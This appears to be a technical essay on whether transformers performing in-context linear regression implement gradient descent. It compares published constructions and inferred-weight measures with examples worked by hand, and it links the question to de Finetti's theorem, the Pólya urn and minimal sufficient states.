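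For the extension to work, the layer must take keys and values only from the examples, not from the query token. Von Oswald and colleagues note that one can drop this restriction if $w_0$ is close to zero. This holds for a single layer, because the query token's value is then also about zero. But a second layer would use the entry $-1.5$ as the target of a third example, and the query entry would end at $-1.95$ instead of $-2.625$.

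After one step from zero, the kernel form looks like a much older method, *kernel smoothing*, which weights each example's target by the example's similarity to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues accept that a single layer is equivalent to kernel smoothing but consider this view too narrow for deeper networks, where later layers work on targets that earlier layers have changed. The difference does not appear in the table because its examples fit a line perfectly, which keeps the coefficients in proportion to the original targets. With the examples $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$ from the previous sections, the ratio of the coefficients is $4$ after one step and about $4.6$ after two.

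The forms always make the same predictions, but they respond differently when their intermediate values are changed. In the weight form, changing $w$ from $0.5$ to $1$ after the first step raises the final prediction from $2.625$ to $3.75$, and the answers to all other queries rise in proportion. Doubling both coefficients in the kernel form has the same effect. No single entry in the target form has this effect. Doubling the query entry to $-3$ changes the answer to that query only, and the second layer makes the same correction as before. Imitating $w=1$ requires changing the targets to $1$ and $2$ and the query entry to $-3$ at the same time. A network that works in the target form therefore satisfies the implementation claim but not the storage claim.

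### Models that are not linear in their weights

The trick requires predictions that are linear in the weights, because only then does a change $\Delta w$ shift each prediction by $\Delta w^\top x$ regardless of $w$. Suppose a model instead predicts $w^2x$, starts at $w=1$ and is trained on the data from the table with a learning rate of $0.04$. The gradient is again $-5$, so $w$ rises to $1.2$ and the prediction for the query rises from $3$ to $1.44\times 3=4.32$. A target form that uses the slope at $w=1$ gives $4.2$. After the second step, the predictions are further apart, at $5.34$ and $4.92$, because the true slope has changed with $w$ while the target form still uses the old one. Correcting this would require information about the current $w$, which the target form was meant to make unnecessary.

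Models that are non-linear only in their *inputs* do not have this problem. If a fixed function $m$ first turns each input into a list of features, the model $w^\top m(x)$ is still linear in $w$, and the scores become $m(x_i)^\top m(x_j)$. A kernel is a function of two inputs that can be written as such a product. Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues uses the MLP of a transformer block as $m$.

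They tested this on sine waves with random heights and shifts, giving the network ten points from each wave. They trained all the weights in one block. In another, they fixed the attention layer to their construction and trained only the rest. The two blocks produced very similar curves, both before and after the attention step. However, the MLP in a transformer processes the targets as well as the inputs, so $m$ isn't quite the function of inputs alone that the theory assumes.

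### Descent on the function itself

One can also remove $w$ from the definition of the algorithm. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, treat the predictor $f$ itself as the thing that descends. They start from $f_0=0$ and repeatedly move $f$ in the direction, among functions of a certain class, that reduces the squared error fastest. For the class of functions that belongs to a kernel $K$, they derive the update

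$$f_{\ell+1}(x)=f_\ell(x)+r\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_i-f_\ell(x_i)\big)\,K(x,x_i),$$

where $r$ is a step size. Each example adds a copy of the kernel centred on its own input, scaled by its residual. If $K(x,x_i)=x^\top x_i$, this is the kernel form from the table.

Cheng and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out this update with one attention layer per step, provided that its attention scores are the values of $K$. As before, each example token holds its residual $y_i-f_\ell(x_i)$, and the query token holds $-f_\ell(x_q)$. Their proposition allows any kernel, including the exponential $\exp(x^\top x')$, which is a softmax without the normalization. This kernel corresponds to a linear model with infinitely many features, so no network could store the model's weight vector $w$, but it can still run gradient descent on the model by storing one residual per example.

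The choice of kernel affects accuracy. If a Gaussian process with kernel $K$ generated the targets, a network whose attention matches $K$ approaches the best possible predictions as the number of layers grows. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, matched attention was the most accurate, and training consistently found the weights that their theory describes.

Gradient descent on functions needs a way to measure the size of a change, which a parameter would otherwise supply. Without such a measure, "the direction that reduces the error fastest" is undefined. Ordinary gradient descent uses the length of $\Delta w$, while functional gradient descent uses a norm on functions, which comes with the kernel.

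The choice changes the algorithm, even when the available predictors are the same. Suppose we treat the coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ from the table as the parameter and do ordinary gradient descent on them. The gradient at zero is $(-5,-10)$, so a step at the rate $0.1$ gives the coefficients $0.5$ and $1$. These give $w=2.5$ and a prediction of $7.5$, whereas gradient descent on $w$ predicts $1.5$. Anyone who claims that a network does gradient descent therefore has to specify a parameter or a norm, even if the network stores neither.

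### A construction that writes the weight vector down

Akyürek and colleagues instead constructed a transformer that stores the weight vector explicitly. They proved that a transformer layer can do any one of four simple operations, such as copying entries from one position to another or multiplying two blocks of entries, and they combined these operations to carry out gradient descent. The transformer copies $x_1$ to the position of $y_1$, computes $w^\top x_1$, subtracts $y_1$ and multiplies the error by $x_1$. It then writes the starting $w$ into the hidden state (the vector at that position), replaces it with the updated $w'$, copies $w'$ to the position of the next input $x_2$ and multiplies the two to get a prediction. Including one for the ridge penalty, there are nine operations, each of which takes one layer.

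Further layers repeat the program for another example, with $w'$ in place of $w$, so each update uses one example, unlike the steps in the table. If the network changes $w$ by $0.1$ times the error times the input, and there is no penalty, the example $(1,2)$ takes $w$ from $0$ to $0.2$, and $(2,4)$ takes it to $0.92$. The prediction for $3$ is then $2.76$. An experimenter who found the right entries of the hidden state could read off $0.92$, or overwrite it and change every later prediction.

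This construction is closer to a real transformer in that it keeps the softmax and the other standard parts. It has to make them do plain arithmetic indirectly, for instance by using the curve of the MLP's activation function at small inputs to approximate multiplication. Von Oswald and colleagues objected that training might never produce such weights. Their own construction is less realistic but simple enough that they could look for it directly in a trained network.

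Linear attention can also produce a weight vector if the task requires one. In *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the input contains an initial estimate of the weight vector $w$, and the network has to output an estimate of $w$ itself. Whether $w$ appears in the activations thus depends on the set-up as well as the type of network.

### A trained layer compared with the construction

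Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on random regression problems to see which weights it would learn. Each problem had ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. They drew the input entries uniformly between $-1$ and $1$ and the true weight vector from a normal distribution, and added no noise to the targets. The query's target entry started at zero, and the training loss included only the error on the query. Every training step used 2,048 new problems.

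For comparison, they took one step of gradient descent from $w=0$, with the learning rate that worked best on 10,000 problems. Both methods had identical losses on 10,000 validation problems. The predictions agreed almost perfectly, and so did the sensitivities, which measure how a prediction changes with the query.

They acknowledged that two different algorithms could still agree this well, so they also compared the weights. The layer's output depends on only two matrix products, the product of the key and query matrices and the product of $P$ and the value matrix. Multiplying the first product by any nonzero number and dividing the second by the same number leaves the output unchanged. After they corrected for this rescaling, a plot showed that the trained products closely matched those of the construction. Averaging the trained and constructed weights gave a layer with the same loss as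 either.

The layer also failed where gradient descent failed. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled up the inputs, a learning rate tuned for inputs between $-1$ and $1$ became too large. Gradient descent's error rose steeply, and the trained layer's error rose with it. The two also matched for larger true weights and for inputs drawn from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. The researchers then applied the layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for a single use. Both methods soon diverged, but with updates scaled down to 75 per cent of their size, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

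The match in the weights is much stronger evidence than the match in the predictions. If the layer has the same weights as the construction, every intermediate quantity will also be the same, and the layer will respond to interventions as the construction would. The claim that this layer implements gradient descent is about as well supported as such a claim can be.

But the layer could compute only a limited set of rules. Its prediction is a sum of products of token entries, so it cannot compute the matrix inverse in the least-squares formula. Ahn and colleagues proved that when the inputs and true weights are normally distributed, a single step of preconditioned gradient descent achieves the lowest possible loss for one such layer. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, this is an ordinary gradient step at the rate $N/(N+d+1)$, or about $0.48$ for ten examples in ten dimensions. *One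 Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) has a similar result for a different distribution of data. So the experiment confirms that training finds the best rule available to one linear layer. It gives little reason to expect the same rule from a network that can compute more rules, and von Oswald and colleagues found that deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent.

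The layer also learns the rule only if it trains on enough different problems. When training reused a fixed set of problems instead of drawing new ones, the layer didn't align with gradient descent if the set was very small. With more than about 2,000 problems, the alignment was almost perfect.

With the softmax in place, a single head couldn't match the loss of gradient descent, and its predictions were clearly less well aligned. Von Oswald and colleagues explain this with the approximation $e^z\approx 1+z$, where $z$ is the score the construction needs and the $1$ adds an unwanted offset. A second head can subtract the offset, and two trained heads did have weights that nearly cancelled in this way. They came much closer to gradient descent but still had trouble reaching its loss.

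*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) is more favourable to the softmax. As the context becomes very long, the output of one suitably set head approaches the direction of one gradient step from zero on the average loss over the whole data distribution. The paper concludes that a softmax head "is a single step of population gradient descent". This slightly overstates the theorem, which leaves a scaling factor that can depend on the query. When the output is a single number, the theorem guarantees only that its sign matches that of the gradient step.

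Another simplification is that each token contained both an input and its target, which are separate in a normal prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with inputs and targets in separate tokens. Its loss fell to that of one gradient step, not two, apparently because the first layer had learned to copy each target next to its input. This worked only when the first layer used softmax.

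### Where the starting value sits

Gradient descent needs an initial weight vector $w_0$, which the prompt does not specify. Von Oswald and colleagues say they cannot directly access it in a trained layer because it is "hidden in $\theta$". They give this as a reason not to expect an exact match with gradient descent from zero.

The construction uses $w_0$ in two places. The value matrix, which is part of $\theta$, contains $w_0$ and uses it to compute the errors $w_0^\top x_i-y_i$. But the query entry must also start at $-w_0^\top x_q$, and that number has to be supplied with the query token. In the experiment the entry was always zero, which is correct only for $w_0=0$.

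If gradient descent starts at $w_0=1$, one step on the data from the table gives $w=1.25$ and the prediction $3.75$. The attention layer computes the change correctly and adds $0.25\times 3=0.75$. The result is $3.75$ if the query entry started at $-3$, but $0.75$ if it started at zero, because the contribution of $w_0$ is then missing.

Starting from zero is sensible if the true weight vectors are centred on zero, as they were in the experiments so far. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, studied problems whose weight vectors are centred on a nonzero prior mean $w_\star$. The natural algorithm is then a gradient step from $w_\star$. With the query entry fixed at zero, linear attention can't reproduce that step, however many heads it has. For instance, if every example is $(0,0)$, the gradient is zero, so the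 prediction should be $w_\star^\top x_q$. But all the keys and values are also zero, so the heads add nothing and the layer predicts zero.

In their experiments, with ten examples in ten dimensions, adding heads reduced the loss up to eleven heads and made almost no difference beyond that. The remaining gap to gradient descent grew in proportion to the squared length of $w_\star$. A plausible explanation for the number eleven is that ten heads can together multiply $w_\star^\top x_q$ by the average squared length of the example inputs, while the eleventh does the gradient step. That average varies by only about 14 per cent from prompt to prompt, so the ten heads would supply the missing term, though only approximately.

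Xie and colleagues also state a theorem that, with contexts of unlimited length, the gradient of the training loss does not vanish at any non-trivial setting of the weights unless $w_\star$ is zero. This seems to be wrong as stated. Their inputs come from a standard normal distribution and their targets have no noise, so with unlimited examples one gradient step from zero with learning rate $1$ recovers the true weight vector, whatever the prior mean. The loss is then zero, its minimum, so its gradient vanishes. The obstacle is real for short contexts, but it should fade as the examples outweigh the starting value.

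Their remedy is to let the query entry start at $w^\top x_q$ (they use the opposite sign convention), where $w$ is a vector of $d$ additional trained numbers. A single head then matched a gradient step from $w_\star$ in both loss and predictions. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) had earlier obtained a trainable starting value by combining the attention layer with a linear MLP. In both designs, the inner parameter's starting value is part of $\theta$ and the same for every prompt, while any change a prompt makes to it exists only as changes to the tokens.

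Xie and colleagues tested a version of the idea on two language models, one with seven billion weights and one with eight billion. The models rated how similar two sentences are, given ten rated pairs as examples. Their ratings improved when the prompt also contained initial guesses from a smaller model. This is weak support for the theory, because those guesses could help almost any method of prediction, whether or not it uses gradient descent to improve an initial guess.

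## Weights inferred from a model's predictions

A regression transformer normally returns one number per query, not a weight vector. In published comparisons with the weight vectors of least squares or gradient descent, researchers infer a weight vector for the network from its predictions. They hold the context fixed, vary the query and work out which weights would give the same predictions.

With the context $D$ fixed, a learning rule becomes a function of the query alone, $f(x)=\mathcal{A}(D)(x)$. TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) likewise describes it as "simply a function" from inputs to predictions once it has its training data, even though "fitting" it only means storing that data.

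### Three procedures

Akyürek and colleagues draw a context, put a set of fresh queries $x'_i$ to the model and fit a weight vector to its answers:

$$\hat w_{\mathcal A}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_i\big(f(x'_i)-w^\top x'_i\big)^2 .$$

To compare two learning rules, they do this for both and average the squared distance between the results:

$$\mathrm{ILWD}(\mathcal A_1,\mathcal A_2)=\mathbb E_{D}\,\mathbb E_{\{x'_i\}}\,\lVert \hat w_{\mathcal A_1}-\hat w_{\mathcal A_2}\rVert^2 .$$

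ILWD stands for "implicit linear weight difference". If a rule already has a weight vector, as ridge regression does, the paper uses that vector instead of fitting one.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, use the same fit under the name of induced weights. They draw many more queries than there are dimensions, from the same distribution as the inputs in the context. With the queries as the rows of $\tilde X$ and the model's answers in $\tilde Y$, the induced weights are

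$$\tilde w=(\tilde X^\top\tilde X)^{-1}\tilde X^\top\tilde Y .$$

Fu and colleagues then compare two rules by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, averaged over contexts of different lengths. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. One gradient step from zero gives $\frac{\eta}{N}X^\top y$, which points the same way for every learning rate $\eta$, so this measure can't distinguish a small step from a large one. They report that ordinary distance led to the same observations in their experiments.

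Von Oswald and colleagues don't fit anything. They take the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query,

$$s(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x},$$

and call it the sensitivity. If $f(x)=w^\top x$, the sensitivity is $w$ at every query. Garg and colleagues had earlier computed the same derivative for their 12-layer network. With at least 20 examples in the context, it pointed almost exactly along the true vector $w^*$. With fewer, it pointed along the part of $w^*$ that the examples reveal.

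These groups describe the result differently. Von Oswald and colleagues say that the derivative yields "the explicit models computed by the algorithm", which suggests that the network has computed a weight vector. Akyürek and colleagues list their measure under "behavioral metrics". Fu and colleagues say that transformers "do not explicitly learn such a weight vector", and give this as the reason for inferring one. They didn't establish this claim by looking inside a trained network, and in their theoretical construction a hidden state holds a weight vector, which a later layer multiplies by the query.

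### Comparing predictions directly

The squared prediction difference, which Akyürek and colleagues use alongside the fitted weights, requires no parameter. For a fixed context, we can relate the two measures exactly by writing each predictor as its best linear fit plus a remainder, $f_1(x)=w_1^\top x+r_1(x)$, and likewise for $f_2$. If the queries have a standard normal distribution, as in their main experiments, and there are enough of them for the fit to settle, then

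$$\mathbb E_x\big(f_1(x)-f_2(x)\big)^2=\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert^2+\mathbb E_x\big(r_1(x)-r_2(x)\big)^2 .$$

The cross term is zero because the residual of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with the inputs. The left side is the squared prediction difference for this context, and the first term on the right is the weight difference.

When both rules are linear in the query, the remainders are zero and the two measures are equal, so reporting both adds no evidence. When they are not linear, the weight difference leaves out the last term. For example, suppose one rule predicts $x^2$ and another always predicts $0$. With standard normal queries, the best line through the origin for $x^2$ has slope zero, because positive and negative queries cancel. The weight difference is then $0$, while the squared prediction difference is $3$.

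Fu and colleagues also compare two rules without using a parameter, by taking the cosine similarity between the errors the rules make on successive examples in a sequence. They used both measures to compare a transformer's layers with the iterations of Newton's method, and saw the same trends with each.

### The match with least squares

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues applied the squared prediction difference and the weight difference to a transformer with 16 layers, four attention heads per layer and hidden vectors of 512 numbers, trained on noiseless linear problems in eight dimensions with 40 examples each. For almost any number of examples, the transformer agreed with least squares to within a squared error of 0.01 on both measures, after adjusting for dimension. Ridge regression, one step of gradient descent on the whole context, and a single pass of gradient descent with one update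 per example all matched the transformer considerably less well. Nearest-neighbour rules, which averaged the outputs of the three closest examples, matched it especially poorly.

Much of this agreement is unsurprising, because eight noiseless examples normally determine $w^*$, and from then on any accurate network will agree with least squares. Contexts with fewer than eight examples are more informative, because infinitely many weight vectors fit them perfectly. In two dimensions, for instance, every vector $(2,b)$ fits the single example $(1,0)\to 2$. Least squares takes the shortest, $(2,0)$, and predicts $2$ for the query $(1,1)$, whereas a network that behaved like $(2,1)$ would predict $3$. The transformer's predictions reliably matched those of the shortest vector. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that it learned this because the true vectors in training came from a normal distribution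 centred on zero, which makes the shortest vector the best guess.

The result is evidence against describing this network as one-step gradient descent, but not against describing it as gradient descent with many steps, which also reaches the least-squares solution from $w=0$. The result is also specific to large networks, since shallower ones matched other rules better.

### Where the queries come from

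If a model's predictions are linear in the query, its predictions on any $d$ linearly independent queries determine the same vector. For example, the prediction for the query $(1,0,\dots,0)$ is the vector's first entry, the prediction for $(0,1,0,\dots,0)$ is its second, and so on. The vector in turn determines every prediction, so the vector and the predictions carry the same information.

If the predictions are not linear in the query, the inferred weight vector depends on which queries are used. In the earlier one-dimensional example, $f(x)=x^2$, the least-squares line through the origin has slope $\mathbb E[x f(x)]/\mathbb E[x^2] = \mathbb E[x^3]/\mathbb E[x^2]$, which depends on the distribution of $x$.

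| Queries drawn uniformly from | Calculation | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (1/4) ÷ (1/3) | 0.75 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 ÷ (4/3) | 1.5 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 ÷ (1/3) | 0 |

The sensitivity does not give a single weight either, since it is $2x$ and differs at every query. The function has no weight for these procedures to find. A good fit does not show that one exists. The line accounts for 15/16 of the mean squared prediction on both of the first two ranges, yet its slope doubles from one to the other.

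More generally, according to *Models as Approximations II* (2016), the slopes of a least-squares fit depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function is non-linear. That result assumes the fitted line can have an intercept, but the formulas of Akyürek and Fu don't include one. Without an intercept, adding a constant to a linear function is enough to make the slope depend on the input distribution. For example, the best line through the origin for $f(x)=1+x$ has slope $2.5$ for queries between 0 and 1, but $1.75$ for queries between 0 and 2.

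A companion paper, *Models as Approximations I* (2014), adds that a linear fit is more likely to look correct over a narrow range. This applies to transformers, because researchers usually draw their queries from the training distribution. Garg and colleagues held a context fixed and moved the query away from the origin in a random direction. The predictions stayed close to the true line at distances typical of training. Scaling queries up to twice their usual size hardly raised the error, which grew slowly beyond that point.

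Many transformers can't be linear over an unlimited range. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) reported that predictions stop at certain "boundary values" and conjectured that the model memorises the largest and smallest values from training. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) found a cause in the architecture. Most transformers rescale their last hidden vector to a limited length before computing the prediction from it. The paper proved that this keeps every prediction below some fixed size $B$, whatever the query, whereas $w^\top x$ can grow without limit unless $w$ is zero.

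A simple stand-in for such a network is a function that equals $x$ up to $1$ and stays at $1$ after that. Its fitted slope is $1$ for queries between 0 and 1, about $0.69$ between 0 and 2, and about $0.15$ between 0 and 10. A paper that reports a weight vector for a real transformer therefore needs to state the range of queries used to fit it.

The range of contexts also needs to be stated. Naim and colleagues trained networks on linear functions with coefficients between $-1$ and $1$, and the mean squared error was about $0.00001$. When they drew the coefficients from a range three times as wide, the error rose to $0.62$, although least squares remained exact. A network trained without the final rescaling had an error of $0.63$, so the limit that rescaling puts on the output isn't the only reason for the failure.

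### Inferred weights and stored weights

These measures can support the claim that a model predicts as if it used a weight vector, for contexts and queries like those tested, but not the claim that it stores one. The procedure also returns a vector for devices that don't contain one.

The lookup table for gradient descent, which stores a separate answer for each whole-number query from 0 to 9, is such a device. For the context $(1,1),(2,4)$, a fit to its ten answers gives a weight of exactly $0.45$, a number that has no special role in the table. Changing the answer for the query $3$ from $1.35$ to $2.70$ raises the fitted weight to about $0.46$ and leaves the other nine answers as they were. So the answers determine the weight, whereas the storage claim requires the weight to determine the answers.

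Trained networks can also give similar predictions while their internal quantities differ. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, trained ten small two-layer transformers to match the predictions of least squares for a line with an intercept. The slope of that line is $C/V$, where $C$ is the covariance of the inputs and outputs in the context and $V$ is the variance of the inputs. With the context held fixed, one trained network's predictions for 100 evenly spaced queries between $-4$ and $4$ closely followed the least-squares line.

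Hagiwara had designed a network that uses its second normalisation step, which scales each vector by the reciprocal of its spread, to divide by $V$. If a trained network does the same, that reciprocal should correlate with $1/V$ across prompts. The correlation was above $0.9$ in only two of the ten networks. One of these had a correlation of $0.99$ and an average squared error of $0.00011$. Another network had a correlation of only $0.35$ but a slightly smaller error, $0.00010$. We can't tell from the low correlation how that network found its answers, but we could hardly have detected the difference by fitting slopes to the two networks' predictions.

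Researchers who use inferred weights can fairly reply that they never claimed to have found a stored vector, and that the inferred one is useful anyway. The squared prediction difference gives only the size of a disagreement. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it is $1$ between the rules $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$ with standard normal queries. The vectors also show that the rules differ only in how they weight the second input, about which the context contained no information.

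Inferred weights can also help test the storage claim. If a network stores a weight vector and multiplies it by each query, the stored vector must equal the inferred one, so an experimenter knows which numbers to look for in the activations. If the predictions are clearly non-linear in the query, the network isn't simply doing that multiplication. The measures are therefore better for refuting a simple version of the storage claim than for supporting it.

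Some statisticians fit weights to an in-context learner's predictions without being interested in how it works. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, estimated regression coefficients for a population when only some of the cases had known outcomes. They gave TabPFN those cases as its context, had it predict an outcome for every case, and fitted a linear regression to the predictions. On five real datasets, this cut the squared error of the coefficients by more than half compared with using the known outcomes alone. In other tests, they fitted logistic and quantile regressions. The statistician chooses the form of the model, and the coefficients describe the population, so the method works whether or not TabPFN contains them.

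Another way to get a weight vector is to train the network to output one. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) calls this task "in-context weight prediction" and contrasts it with earlier work in which the network predicted only the answer to a query. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the task to classification. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) studies it for linear regression with a chain of thought, in which the network generates intermediate steps before its final estimate. When those steps are estimates of $w$, each one becomes input to the next, so an experimenter can overwrite one and see whether the later estimates change.

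## When predictions alone imply that a parameter exists

Some patterns of prediction imply that a parameter exists. A weight vector fitted to a model's answers is weak evidence of one, because fitting returns a vector whatever rule the model follows. By de Finetti's theorem, a learner whose predictions satisfy a certain symmetry predicts as if it were estimating a fixed unknown quantity. Another argument starts from what a learner must remember about its data to make its predictions. The two arguments lead to different parameters, and gradient descent requires one that changes as examples come in.

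### De Finetti's theorem and the Pólya urn

Suppose each outcome in an infinite sequence is red or black. A rule that gives a probability for the next outcome, given the earlier ones, also gives a probability for any finite sequence, which is the product of its successive predictions. The infinite sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering the outcomes in a finite sequence never changes that finite sequence's probability.

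In the 1930s, the statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that every infinite exchangeable sequence of this kind is a *mixture* of coin tosses. There is a probability distribution $\mu$ over the possible biases $b$ of a coin such that any particular sequence with $r$ reds in $n$ outcomes has the probability

$$\int_0^1 b^{\,r}(1-b)^{n-r}\,d\mu(b).$$

This is the same as drawing a bias $b$ from $\mu$ once and then tossing a coin with that bias $n$ times. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) reviews this result and its extensions. Only one $\mu$ fits a given rule, and $b$ is the value that both the proportion of reds and the predictions approach in the long run.

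The Pólya urn, a standard example, starts with one red and one black ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After $n$ draws with $r$ reds, the urn contains $n+2$ balls, of which $r+1$ are red, so the next ball is red with probability

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2}.$$

No bias appears in this rule. But red, red, black has probability $\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac14=\frac1{12}$, and black, red, red has probability $\frac12\cdot\frac13\cdot\frac24=\frac1{12}$. In general, a sequence of $n$ draws with $r$ reds has probability $r!\,(n-r)!/(n+1)!$ in any order, so the draws are exchangeable. The integral of $b^r(1-b)^{n-r}$ from 0 to 1 equals this probability, so $\mu$ is the uniform distribution.

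The urn's rule is therefore identical to a form of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a distribution over the possible biases, and reweights each bias by how well it predicts the data. The result is the *posterior*. With a uniform prior, the average bias under the posterior is $(r+1)/(n+2)$.

Someone who sees only the colours can't distinguish the urn from a coin whose bias somebody picked at random beforehand. Yet the coin has its bias before the first toss, while the share of red balls in the urn changes at every draw. Adding 1,000 black balls after the tenth draw would make later reds less likely, whereas rewriting the record of past tosses wouldn't affect the coin. Similarly, two programs could make the same predictions about the urn, one by counting reds and the other by storing a probability curve over all possible biases.

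The same predictions also fit gradient descent. Let $p$ be the current prediction after $n$ draws, and let $x$ be $1$ if the next ball is red and $0$ if it is black. The new prediction is

$$p' = p+\frac{1}{n+3}(x-p),$$

which is a gradient step on the squared error $\frac12(p-x)^2$ with a learning rate that falls over time. In the Bayesian description, $b$ never changes, and the data only change the learner's beliefs about it. In the gradient description, every draw changes $p$. De Finetti's theorem guarantees $b$, but the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent needs something like $p$.

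The theorem also requires an infinite sequence. Suppose somebody draws both balls from an urn containing one red and one black. Red-black and black-red each have probability $\frac12$, so the draws are exchangeable, but no mixture of coin tosses gives these probabilities. Two reds never occur, and a mixture rules them out only if the bias towards red is certain to be zero, but then the first ball could never be red. The two draws also can't be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence, because two of any three draws share a colour, so by symmetry the first two would sometimes match.

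The difference from coin tosses shrinks as the number of balls grows. With 50 balls of each colour, the probability of two reds is 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. A language model with a limited context length defines predictions only for finite sequences, so the theorem holds exactly only if the model's prediction rule can be extended consistently to longer ones.

Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that together make a prediction rule exchangeable. Its predictions must not depend on the order of past outcomes, and after any past, the next two outcomes must be equally probable in either order. Suppose a rule predicts red with probability $\frac12$ at first, $\frac23$ after one red and $\frac12$ after one black. These predictions meet the first condition because a single past outcome can't be reordered, but they fail the second because red-black has probability $\frac16$ and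 black-red has probability $\frac14$. So the theorem may not apply to a network even if shuffling the examples in its prompt never changes its answer.

### Parameters as summaries of predictions

De Finetti thought that probability statements should concern only things people can observe. On this view, a parameter is a tool for getting from past observations to predictions. A *predictive* school of statisticians still works this way. Fortini and Petrone treat the sequence of predictions as the learning rule and derive any parameter from it. They regard it as an advantage that predictions, unlike conclusions about parameters, can be checked against facts.

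Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) argue in *Martingale posterior distributions* that uncertainty about a parameter comes from missing observations. If we had the whole infinite dataset, we could calculate the parameter exactly. In one example, they drew ten numbers from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, for which the Bayesian estimate of the mean was 1.84. They then simulated 1,000 further observations, drawing each from the predictive distribution given all the earlier ones and updating the estimate after each draw. Separate runs settled on different values, and the spread of those values closely matched the ordinary posterior.

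Fong and colleagues also do without the prior. They specify predictions directly, simulate the missing data and calculate whatever quantity they want from the completed dataset. Later work, some of it by Fong and Walker, has extended the method to quantile regression, time series and other problems, according to *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026).

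The more usual view is that the parameter comes first. A statistician chooses a model with an unknown parameter, puts a prior on it, calculates the posterior and then derives predictions. Fortini and Petrone acknowledge that this approach has practical advantages, since an interpretable model can incorporate valuable knowledge and it is hard to write down exchangeable predictions without one. The parameter may also be a physical fact. When somebody draws with replacement from an urn with fixed but unknown contents, the proportion of red balls exists before any prediction and explains the colours drawn.

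The two approaches give the same predictions wherever both apply, so comparing them can't settle whether parameters or predictions come first. For a network, the dispute is partly empirical, because an experimenter may still find a stored parameter even though the predictive school is right that the network's answers don't require one.

### The minimal state

We can define a parameter that changes with the data by asking which datasets a learner has to distinguish. Two datasets count as the same if they lead to the same predictions now and after any sequence of further examples is added to both. A learner that reads examples one at a time and keeps only a memory of them must have different memories for datasets that differ in this sense. It needs no other distinctions, so the smallest sufficient memory has one state for each class of equivalent datasets. The Myhill–Nerode theorem in computer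 science uses the same idea to determine how many states a machine needs to recognise a set of strings.

Under the urn's rule, the minimal state is the pair $(r,n)$. The current prediction alone doesn't determine how the next draw will change it. The probability of red is $\frac12$ both before any draws and after one red and one black. A red draw then raises it to $\frac23$ in the first case but only to $\frac35$ in the second.

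Least squares has the same problem. In one dimension, a single example $(1,2)$ gives a slope of $2$, and so do two copies of it. If we add the example $(1,4)$ to each dataset, the slopes become

$$\frac{2+4}{2}=3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2+2+4}{3}=\frac83 .$$

A learner that kept only $w=2$ could not give both answers. To give both, a learner has to keep $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, which are $1$ and $2$ for the single example but $2$ and $4$ for the two copies. In the 20 dimensions that Garg and colleagues used, these contain 230 distinct numbers, whereas $w$ contains 20.

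*Online* gradient descent, which takes one step per example, needs to store only $w$ between examples. With a learning rate of $0.5$ and a start at zero, the example $(1,2)$ gives $w=1$, and so does the example $(2,1)$. Adding $(1,4)$ then gives $2.5$ in both cases. The two runs will agree after any further examples too, because the next $w$ depends only on the current $w$ and the new example.

This is not true of every kind of gradient descent. One step from zero on the average loss over the whole context, with a learning rate of $0.1$, gives $w=0.2$ whether the context contains one copy of $(1,2)$ or two. If $(1,4)$ is then added, the same procedure gives $0.3$ for the context with one copy and about $0.267$ for the context with two. A network could therefore do gradient descent on its context and still need to store more than $w$ when the context grows.

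| Learning rule | What later predictions depend on |
|---|---|
| Pólya urn | Number of reds and number of draws |
| Online gradient descent, fixed learning rate | $w$ |
| Online gradient descent, learning rate that falls with each example | $w$ and number of examples |
| Least squares | $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ |
| Nearest neighbour | Every distinct example |

A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the data that contains everything relevant to the parameter. Fortini and Petrone use a predictive version of this idea to combine the two arguments. For complicated data, de Finetti's theorem guarantees only an unknown distribution, which may take infinitely many numbers to describe. But if a summary of fixed length is enough for every prediction, and predictions vary smoothly with it, the summary converges to a parameter of fixed length. In the urn, the proportion of reds is such a summary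 for any given number of draws, and it converges to $b$.

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) applies this reasoning to language models. If a model's predictions about exchangeable data depend only on some vector, that vector must be a sufficient statistic and so determine the posterior. But in the urn example, the prediction of $\frac12$ determines the posterior only if the number of draws is also known.

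The argument from minimal states is weaker for transformers than for a learner with a small memory. When a query arrives, attention can use the activations at every example, so a transformer could match least squares without computing $X^\top X$. Its activations must contain enough information to recover the minimal state, but copies of the examples would meet that requirement.

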